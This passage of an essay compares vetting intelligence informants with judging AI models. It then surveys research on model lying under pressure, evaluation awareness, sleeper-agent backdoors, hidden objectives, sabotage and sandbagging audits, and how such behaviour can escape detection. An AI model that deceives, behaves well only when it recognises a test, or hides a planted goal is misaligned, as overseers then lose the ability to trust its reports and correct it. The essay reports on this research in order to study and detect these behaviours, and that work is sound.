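The best public evidence of how such rules work in practice is the Department of Justice inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019). It found that the FBI spent an average of $42 million a year on payments to informants, and that nearly a fifth of its informants were long-term. Many FBI informants report on criminals rather than foreign governments, but the FBI has to answer the same questions about their honesty and loyalties.

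In May 2019 nearly half of the FBI's long-term informants were waiting for their five-year review. The number of headquarters staff working on validation had fallen from 213 in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019. The FBI had cut the jobs because it expected budget cuts in 2013, and when those budget cuts did not come as expected, it gave the positions to its field offices. From July 2017 to August 2018 one person handled all the long-term reviews. She then trained her successor, although she said she had not received adequate training herself.

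The FBI planned for 18 analysts to complete two long-term reviews each per quarter, which comes to 144 a year, or 720 in five years. The FBI keeps its number of long-term informants secret, but if it had more than 720, those analysts could not have met the five-year rule even without a backlog.

Part of the backlog was deliberate. In 2013 the FBI began ranking informants by risk, and a long-term informant with no other risk factor could not reach the top priority group. In 2015 it stopped counting length of service as a risk. Officials told the auditors that length of service was not a useful indicator. With limited staff, the FBI had good reason to examine the riskiest informants first, but officials changed the system without seeking to change the guidelines. Long service can also be a warning sign, as the CIA's Cuban agents showed.

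### What the validators could not write down

The reviews that did take place were limited. For long-term informants, validators examined one year of the file in depth, searched some databases and analysed the informant's contributions, but they did not have to corroborate the information. Guidance discouraged them from drawing conclusions.

Analysts who reviewed the informants in the FBI's most significant cases received similar instructions to state only facts. One said he could phone the handling agent to recommend a polygraph or an operational test but could not put the recommendation in the report. Several officials told the auditors that this was because the defence may be entitled to see documents that cast doubt on an informant who testifies, and because some prosecutors would not use an informant with negative information in his file.

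That is a drawback, but leaving the doubts out does not make the informant more reliable. The next handling agent starts without the warning, and a prosecutor may unknowingly fail to make a disclosure the law requires. If a file contains no criticism, a reader also cannot tell whether the validator found none or was not allowed to record it.

Field offices could also choose which significant informants headquarters examined. Some officials suspected the offices of sending "softballs", informants with no serious risks, to protect the ones they wanted to keep using. The auditors did not test this suspicion, but they found that in 718 reviews between March 2017 and September 2018, field offices closed 39 informants and kept 679. Headquarters agreed with every decision to keep an informant. If it would have agreed whatever the field office decided, its approval added no evidence about any of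 the 679.

The committee that reviewed long-term informants intervened much more often. In about a third of 414 decisions between February 2016 and November 2018, it closed the informant or attached a condition, question or recommendation. In one case it asked the FBI to close an informant who was a child sex offender. Some other interventions concerned paperwork, so the committee found serious problems in fewer than a third of the files. But two members generally made all the decisions, and the committee did not have to review informants used in national security investigations or to collect foreign intelligence, whom a foreign service has the most reason to control.

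The Department of Justice OIG made 16 recommendations, including that validators record their conclusions and that headquarters check the field offices' choices. Such reforms can take a long time. On 31 August 2026 the OIG still listed as open six of the 11 recommendations from its Leung review, including one to continue headquarters reviews and give them enough resources. A recommendation may stay open for administrative reasons, so the list is only modest evidence that the FBI has failed to act.

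### Steele's sub-source

In December 2019, the inspector general published a second report on the FBI, covering its investigation of links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer and paid FBI source, had written reports alleging such links. The FBI used some of these reports in applications to a secret court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser.

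Steele had relied mainly on one sub-source, who collected information from his own contacts. The FBI interviewed the sub-source in January 2017, which was the right way to test the reports. He said that Steele had overstated his information, and that much of it was hearsay and casual talk. The FBI then told the court that the sub-source had been truthful and cooperative, but did not reveal that he had contradicted Steele's reports. A judge would naturally have taken this as support for the reports, even though they were less credible if the sub-source was telling the truth.

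The Justice Department later conceded that the last two of its four applications lacked sufficient grounds. A special counsel charged the sub-source, Igor Danchenko, with lying to the FBI about his own sources, but a jury acquitted him in October 2022. The acquittal does not make Steele's reports any more reliable, because the jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved that Danchenko lied to the FBI.

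### Alexander Smirnov

Steele's reports passed through several people, but Alexander Smirnov gave his false story directly to the FBI. IBTimes UK's *Disgraced FBI Informant Alexander Smirnov Admits Fabricating $10M Biden Bribery Hoax* reports that Smirnov had been an FBI informant since 2010. In June 2020 he told his handler that while Joe Biden was vice president, executives of Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, had paid him and his son Hunter $5 million each to stop a criminal investigation.

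The FBI had ways to check Smirnov's story. Corn (2026), in *Trump's DOJ Is Helping a Convicted FBI Informant Tied to Russian Intelligence*, reports that it conflicted with what he had previously told his handler about Burisma, and that there was no active investigation of the company at the time of the supposed bribes. An informant is unlikely to forget a bribe to the vice president, even though people often remember new details later. If an honest informant who knew of such a bribe would omit it from his earlier reports one time in twenty, the omission is twenty times as likely from someone who invented the bribe later, since he would always have omitted it.

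The FBI reviewed the allegation and correctly decided there was nothing to it. Smirnov's handler had recorded it on a standard form, with a note that nobody had confirmed the story. But three years later Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the form and passed it to House Republicans, who made it central to their attempt to impeach President Biden.

Smirnov pleaded guilty in December 2024 to causing the creation of a false record and to tax evasion. TRT World's *Ex-FBI informant who fabricated claims about Biden gets 6 years in prison* quotes prosecutors as arguing that he had exploited the FBI's trust to influence the 2020 election. After Trump returned to office, prosecutors said they would review their theory of the case and joined the defence in asking for Smirnov's release during his appeal, according to Arab News' *US prosecutors seek release of ex-FBI informant who admitted fabricating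 claims*. The Associated Press' *Ex-FBI informant who made up bribery story about the Bidens will stay in prison* reports that the judge refused. By June 2026 Smirnov was out on furlough.

In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting Smirnov's attempt to withdraw his guilty plea. *Why Is Trump’s DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?* (Corn, 2026) explains that the appeal concerns whether the judge followed a term of the plea deal about credit for time in custody. A ruling for Smirnov would not show that his story was true. The hearing was due on 17 September, and no ruling had been reported by early October.

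It is still unclear whether Smirnov was only a fabricator. Prosecutors said that when investigators questioned him again in September 2023, he promoted a new false story after meeting Russian officials. He later admitted that some of his material came from people linked to Russian intelligence. Corn suspects a Russian operation, but writes that no inspector general or congressional inquiry has examined the case. Smirnov may have invented the bribery story himself and later accepted material from the Russians, or they may have been helping him from the start.

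### Artificial intelligence on both sides

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published proposals in September 2025 for using AI in human intelligence. The proposals are not evidence that AI can reliably tell an honest source from a false one, and public documents do not show any agency relying on AI to make that decision.

A more modest use would be to search files for links that officers have missed, such as two informants who rely on the same sub-source. This would have been difficult with the FBI's records at the time of the audit, because its informant database did not track sub-sources abroad. One supervisor also thought many agents clicked through the database's forms without caring whether their entries were accurate. A program would also need to treat contradictions cautiously, since honest people's accounts change from one interview to the next about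 as much as liars' do.

AI could also help fabricators. If a refugee with no technical training had given a workable design for Curveball's trailers, it would have been strong evidence, but much weaker if an AI model could have supplied the design. A forger could ask a model to check his letter for references to an outdated constitution or a date that fell on the wrong day of the week. An officer would then learn less from a polished report, and more from meeting its author without warning and asking him to draw the building where he says he worked.

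## Can an AI system be questioned as a human source is?

People now ask AI models questions whose answers they lack the time or skill to check. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to requests. Its reply may contain the result of a long calculation, an estimate that the chance of a coup is 15 per cent, or a claim that it ran every test on a piece of software. Users who cannot check such a reply are in much the same position as the officer listening to the clerk in the transport ministry.

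A model may give a false reply because it is mistaken, because the request called for an answer and it had none, so it invented one, or because it is deceiving the questioner. In the last case, its answer contradicts what it treats as true in other settings. These correspond roughly to the honest but mistaken source, the fabricator and the controlled source. The last comparison is loose, since a model might deceive because a user instructed it to, because its developer trained it to, or because training gave it a goal that nobody intended.

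Mistakes and inventions by AI systems are both well documented. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes Claude models claiming to have tools that nobody gave them or making up the contents of missing inputs. Mythos Preview scored only 80 per cent on a test of whether models reject false premises.

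Deception is harder to establish, because researchers must show that the model had a different answer available. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pressed a model to state something false or trained it to hide something. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its later model Claude Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties", but this is the developer's judgement of its own product.

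### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models contradict themselves when they have a reason to lie. Their benchmark, or standard set of test questions, contains 1,500 cases. Suppose a company instructs a model to promote a painkiller, and a customer asks whether the drug is addictive. A test of this kind has four steps:

1. The researchers put the customer's question to the model, with the company's instructions, and record what it states.
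2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times, without the company's instructions. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count them as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie.
4. They compare the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

A wrong answer to a known-answer question may be a lie or a mistake. MASK can distinguish the two by comparing the model's answers with each other. An officer could hardly do this with the clerk, who would remember his first answer and still have the same reason to lie.

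| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no clear belief | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 35.8% |

The benchmark's honesty score is the percentage of cases in which the model did not lie. On this measure, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored about 87 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 73, although Claude answered honestly more than three times as often. The small model probably had few stable beliefs to contradict. The lack of stable beliefs also complicates the finding that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but scored lower on honesty. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had no clear belief, the link between computing power and dishonesty weakened.

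Many newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, scores range from about 42 to 96 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 95.4 per cent in Anthropic's tests. But between a quarter and a third of the answers on the leaderboard are evasions or cases without a clear belief, so a model that scores 95 may be explicitly honest only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), however, summarises a study using the MASK method in which about 83 per cent of models yielded to pressure. The results may differ because the studies tested different models or counted evasions differently.

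Many of the lies that models tell in the MASK benchmark are more like a human source inventing reports to please a customer than like hostile deception. The motive comes from the request, and in about half of the disinformation cases the model is directly asked to take a position that contradicts its belief. Ren and colleagues assumed from the situation that the model intended to mislead and did not test for intent separately.

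MASK can also miss deception, because it checks each reply for only one claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same reply. When another model read the full conversations, it frequently found lies in replies MASK had labelled honest. These misses matter less when comparing models than when judging a single reply.

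It is also uncertain how well a MASK score predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested twelve models as the impostor in a social deception game and found no significant relation between their MASK scores and their win rates. Twelve models are too few to settle the question, and winning depends on skill at deception as well as willingness to deceive.

### Two probabilities that must add up to 1

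A questioner can check a model's forecast about 2035 against its other forecasts, even though the outcome is not yet known. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for sets of answers that cannot all be right in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in about 20 per cent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in a few. An amateur could detect these errors without knowing which side was winning.

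The same idea works for forecasts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a general will lose his post this year and, in a separate conversation, a probability of 0.6 that he will keep it. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A bettor who used those probabilities as prices would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the general goes and 60 cents for one worth $1 if the general stays, and would lose 10 cents either way.

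The model's first and second answers amount to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 that the general will lose his post. Because they differ by 0.1, at least one must be off by 0.05 or more from the probability the evidence supports. But the contradiction doesn't show which. The first answer is right if the evidence supports 0.5, the second is right if it supports 0.4, and both are badly wrong if it supports 0.9.

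Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would always pass, and so would one that gave 0.99 to the wrong outcome for the general and 0.01 to the right one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and measured violations by the profit that a bettor could guarantee himself. If *a* is the probability given for an event and *b* the probability given for its negation, the violation is

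−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.1, but they give about 0.057, because the formula penalises errors more heavily when an answer is near 0 or 1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of the pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of those based on news articles.

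Some checks also gave a good indication of which models forecast accurately. Under one rule, the probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Violations of the negation rule, which is the easiest to check, were a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same question sets.

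Correcting a model's answers to satisfy one rule did not reliably improve its forecasts or make its answers satisfy the other rules. Training for accuracy may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of events it had forecast also made it more consistent, although the researchers were not aiming for consistency.

Newer models still contradict themselves, some far more than others. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models about the next day's share prices, with each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2 per cent of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for an event and its negation missed the correct total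 of 1 by 0.12. The gap was 0.29 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's calculations for the first word of its answer.

A model questioned in separate sessions cannot use its memory of one answer to prepare the next, as a human liar with a memorised story can. Even so, if the model contradicts itself, that is much stronger evidence that it is unreliable than that it is lying.

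### When several models agree

A user who doubts one model can ask another, but the second may make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

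Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An officer who saw two sources make the same mistakes this often would suspect a common sub-source.

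Several studies from 2026 confirm that a majority vote among models is weaker evidence than it seems. In the test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less often than the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often missed it.

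Forecasts and numerical estimates show the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.59 between the errors of different small models in rough numerical estimates. With *n* estimates and a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

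*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Thirty different models therefore count as about 1.65 independent ones. For thirty answers from the same model, where the correlation was about 0.91, the formula gives only 1.1.

Models can also all get the same question wrong more often than their average correlation suggests. In one part of *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model was wrong on 3.3 per cent of the questions, while a standard calculation predicted 0.11 per cent. The paper treats this thirtyfold gap as an overestimate. Some apparent shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key, with capable models marked wrong for correct answers.

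Consulting a second model still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covered twelve models and 224 programming problems, voting helped less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Mixing models worked better than asking one repeatedly. But coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same underlying model.

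### Copies, reruns and internal states

Police try to question suspects separately before they can agree on a story. Anyone with access to a model can start a hundred identical copies, give each a differently worded question, and be sure that none has seen the others' answers. Repeated runs can also expose behaviour that a single run would miss. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of the MASK cases on one run, but in 63 per cent of them it lied at least once in ten runs.

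A questioner can even ask a model to judge its own answer, something a controlled human source would seldom do honestly. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, and its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels 83.6 per cent of the time. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a similar test on models whose developers had trained them to censor some information, in which asking the same model whether its answer was deceptive worked well as a lie detector.

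Researchers can also inspect and alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), altering them raised the MASK honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. An officer has no comparable way to make a human source more honest. However, this method would not correct a model's sincere mistakes.

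Detecting lies from a model's activations has been less successful. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and then on 13 trained to hide something. One of the trained models assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine grammar when translating a user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers asked it about the user's sex and, for comparison, about things it had no reason to hide, such as the user's hair colour.

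Three of the detectors used activations or the probabilities of particular answers. Their typical accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was between 81 and 85 per cent on the instructed liars but only 50 to 65 per cent on the trained liars, where 50 per cent is chance. If the best of these made errors equally often on lies and honest answers, its likelihood ratio would be only 0.65 / 0.35, about 1.9. The fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning before each answer, was still 82 per cent accurate on the trained liars. But the researchers had selected trained models whose hidden beliefs showed in that reasoning, which made their lies easier to detect.

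Lie detection in people has a similar weakness when the subjects are trained agents. With models, it is also unclear whether they believe anything different from what they state. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, may have come to treat it as green, or may have learned only to produce the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

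### No past to check

Investigators exposed Curveball partly through his former supervisors and his travel records. A model has no former classmates or employers to interview, and users often can't find out what text it learned from. Its track record may also be a poor guide to the version that replaces it.

A model's answers can also change with details that should not matter. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant information to a question could make a model's forecasts about ten times as inconsistent. Adding relevant information, such as a news headline about the company in question, could also make forecasts less consistent. Randomness explains only part of such changes. Fluri and colleagues asked older models the identical question several times and found that chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the serious contradictions they had seen between reworded questions.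 *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test of whether a model gives the same probability to an event under different descriptions.

Finally, a model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training, just as a fabricator may have the ministry's telephone directory. Researchers therefore keep some questions private or ask about events after the training ended. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, used share prices starting ten days after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely. These precautions prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, but it may still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

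## Does an AI system's good record on checkable work justify trust in the rest?

People often decide how far to trust an AI model by looking at the work they can check. A company might find that a model's programs pass their tests and its sums are right, and so also rely on the model's opinion that a new design is safe. This inference can fail if the unchecked tasks are harder than the checked ones or different in kind, or if the model behaves differently when nobody is checking.

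### Harder and different tasks

A model can fail at unchecked work without any deception, because it is worse at that kind of work. Suppose a company can check 80 per cent of a model's answers and finds 98 per cent of those correct. The model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 78.4 per cent, if all the other answers are wrong, to 98.4 per cent, if they are all right. Checking more answers of the same kind would hardly narrow that range.

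The company would learn much more by having experts check a random sample of the answers it normally does not check. If they examined 200 and found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 1.5 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 200 would be free of errors only about one time in twenty. But the company leaves those answers unchecked because experts are slow and expensive, or because nobody knows the correct answers.

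Mathematics gives some idea of how well success on easier problems carries over to harder ones. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* recalls that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students whose problems have known answers. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, made up of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to judge without experts. OpenAI estimated that its model solved at least five. Newer models have since gone much further, but in February no one could have used the Olympiad results to decide which research proofs to believe.

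A record can also mislead when someone has chosen what it includes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders can't estimate the chance that the model's next proof is right unless OpenAI also discloses how often the model gave wrong proofs for those problems.

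### Can a model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could build an excellent record and still be unsafe to use.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The highest score was 83 per cent overall, and 95 per cent for transcripts in which a model used software tools to carry out tasks.

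*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with twelve models and 746 transcripts. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. But the results depended partly on the choice of transcripts, and a different mix could change the ranking, because every model tended to take conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models for real use.

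Asking the models about the possibility of a test also alerted them to it, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not check. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by giving wrong answers.

Imperfect recognition leaves tests some value. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in one task in twenty when it believes the task is real. A developer gives it 300 tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, it takes 30 for real use, and the chance that it misbehaves at least once is

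1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If the system recognises 99 per cent of the tests, it mistakes only three for real use, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. Making some tests harder to recognise may therefore help more than adding hundreds of obvious ones.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. It may do something harmful because it has detected that the people in the scenario aren't real, and the test then makes it look worse than it is.

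### What models mention and what they register

Researchers also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this rate had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests differed, so these figures cannot be used to judge which model was more aware.

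*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one of the most advanced models was safe, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This was sensible, because any good behaviour the evaluator reported could also have come from a model that behaved well only in tests.

A model that never mentions testing may still distinguish tests from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues searched the activations of six openly available models for a pattern that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. At the best point in each model, the pattern ranked a test question and a conversation correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to test questions showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. Some of the pattern may reflect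 style, since a question from a standard test reads differently from a chat, and a model can detect that difference without inferring who is asking.

There is better evidence that awareness can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the activations associated with awareness, and the models then behaved differently in ways that mattered for safety. These experiments don't show how often awareness changes what a model does in ordinary use.

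### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in tests and badly in use. Such a model could behave helpfully until a harmless-looking cue, such as the year given in its instructions, indicated that it was in use (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). Standard safety training methods did not remove the behaviour (*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, 2025).

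If a model misbehaves only after a certain year, a safe model would be just as likely to give the same thousand safe answers before that year, so those answers don't help distinguish the two. Similarly, in Sobel's model, an enemy sends true reports until a lie would benefit him enough, so those reports don't help distinguish him from a friend.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove it, not that ordinary training would produce it. Researchers have since tried to detect such behaviour without knowing what triggers it, for example by looking for changes in the meaning of a model's replies or differences in its activations. Someone still has to test whether these methods work in practice, using a model whose hidden behaviour the people testing it don't know.

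### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. Access probably made the difference, though with four teams it is hard to rule out skill or luck.

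Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same problem to an AI auditor. The auditor succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42 per cent when researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were again essential. Anthropic had used this problem while developing the auditor, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

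*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

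| What the auditor could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and changes to activations meant to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a second AI model that wrote varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them in isolation but did not help the auditor, which overlooked the evidence or could not interpret it. The best tools also lost most of their advantage on models that had learned their behaviour from examples and been trained most thoroughly not to confess. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the auditor always made ten guesses, so the scores don't measure how often it would accuse a harmless model.

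An Anthropic audit, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), compared three models trained to sabotage the company's work with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to study the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

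The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its files also contained transcripts incriminating the other two, but averaging the scores across thousands of transcripts hid them. Bowman found them by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. It was also so small that someone who knew there were three saboteurs among the five models would have a one in ten chance of guessing all three.

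Audits of models that deliberately underperform have similar limits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such models would escape detection. It also warns that a method that works once the auditors know the answer might not have worked before they knew it.

An audit that finds nothing should raise confidence only modestly. Suppose an audit detects a hidden behaviour 58 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models. A clean result is then about 2.1 times as likely for a harmless model as for one with a hidden behaviour (0.90 / 0.42). A developer who was 80 per cent sure that a model was harmless would become about 90 per cent sure.

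### Proofs that a computer can check

Some claims can be trusted regardless of the record of whoever makes them. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, the theorem written in Lean follows from its assumptions, even if the author has been wrong or dishonest about everything else. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and each of the ten results came with a Lean proof.

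Infobae reported at the end of November that about 42 per cent of the main results in October's much larger release had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after publishing them, because of a sign error in one argument that two other papers depended on. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch, correcting some proofs and clarifying some assumptions. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts in the collection.

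The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the original 722. The share with errors could be much higher, because mathematicians have not finished checking the rest. Sutherland expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof.

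The many verified results show that the model can do research mathematics, which is a reason to take its other manuscripts seriously enough to check them. They are not enough reason to trust those manuscripts unchecked, because the verified proofs may be the ones that were easiest to write in Lean. The proofs that are hardest to write out in full may also be the most likely to contain a hidden gap.

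People still have to check some things about a verified proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that Lean does not establish whether a result is new or important, or whether the Lean proof matches the accompanying article. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so a reader could accept the theorem while distrusting the published explanation.

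When OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. During that time, outsiders had only the company's word. Most of what people want to know from a model or a spy cannot take the form of a proof. A transport ministry clerk who reports that tankers went to a missile base, for example, cannot supply a proof that software such as Lean could check.

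### How far does a model resemble a controlled source?

A model with a good test record resembles a controlled source, partly because it may be able to distinguish tests from other tasks, and partly because its training has rewarded it for passing tests. Suppose a developer retrains a model each time it fails a safety test, then repeats the test. When the model finally passes, the fault may be gone, or the model may have learned only to pass that test.

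However, a controlled source has the support of a hostile service, as GARBO had MI5's. A model can behave differently in tests without such support, because it may have learned to be more careful with questions that resemble its training. Someone could also plant a loyalty in a model by tampering with its training, which would make it much more like a controlled source. Even then, investigators could search the training data for traces of the tampering, whereas a case officer cannot examine an agent's years with the other side in the same way.

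Researchers can also create models with known faults and count how many their audits miss, whereas no such figure is public for human sources. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so the audits' success rates are only a rough guide, but they still give a developer reason not to rely heavily on an audit that finds no faults.

Most of these advantages belong to the company that built the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American that claims about OpenAI's unreleased model solving problems unaided should count as unverified until others can run it. Even after a release, most customers can only ask a model questions. The one team that failed to find the hidden objective in 2025 had the same limited access.
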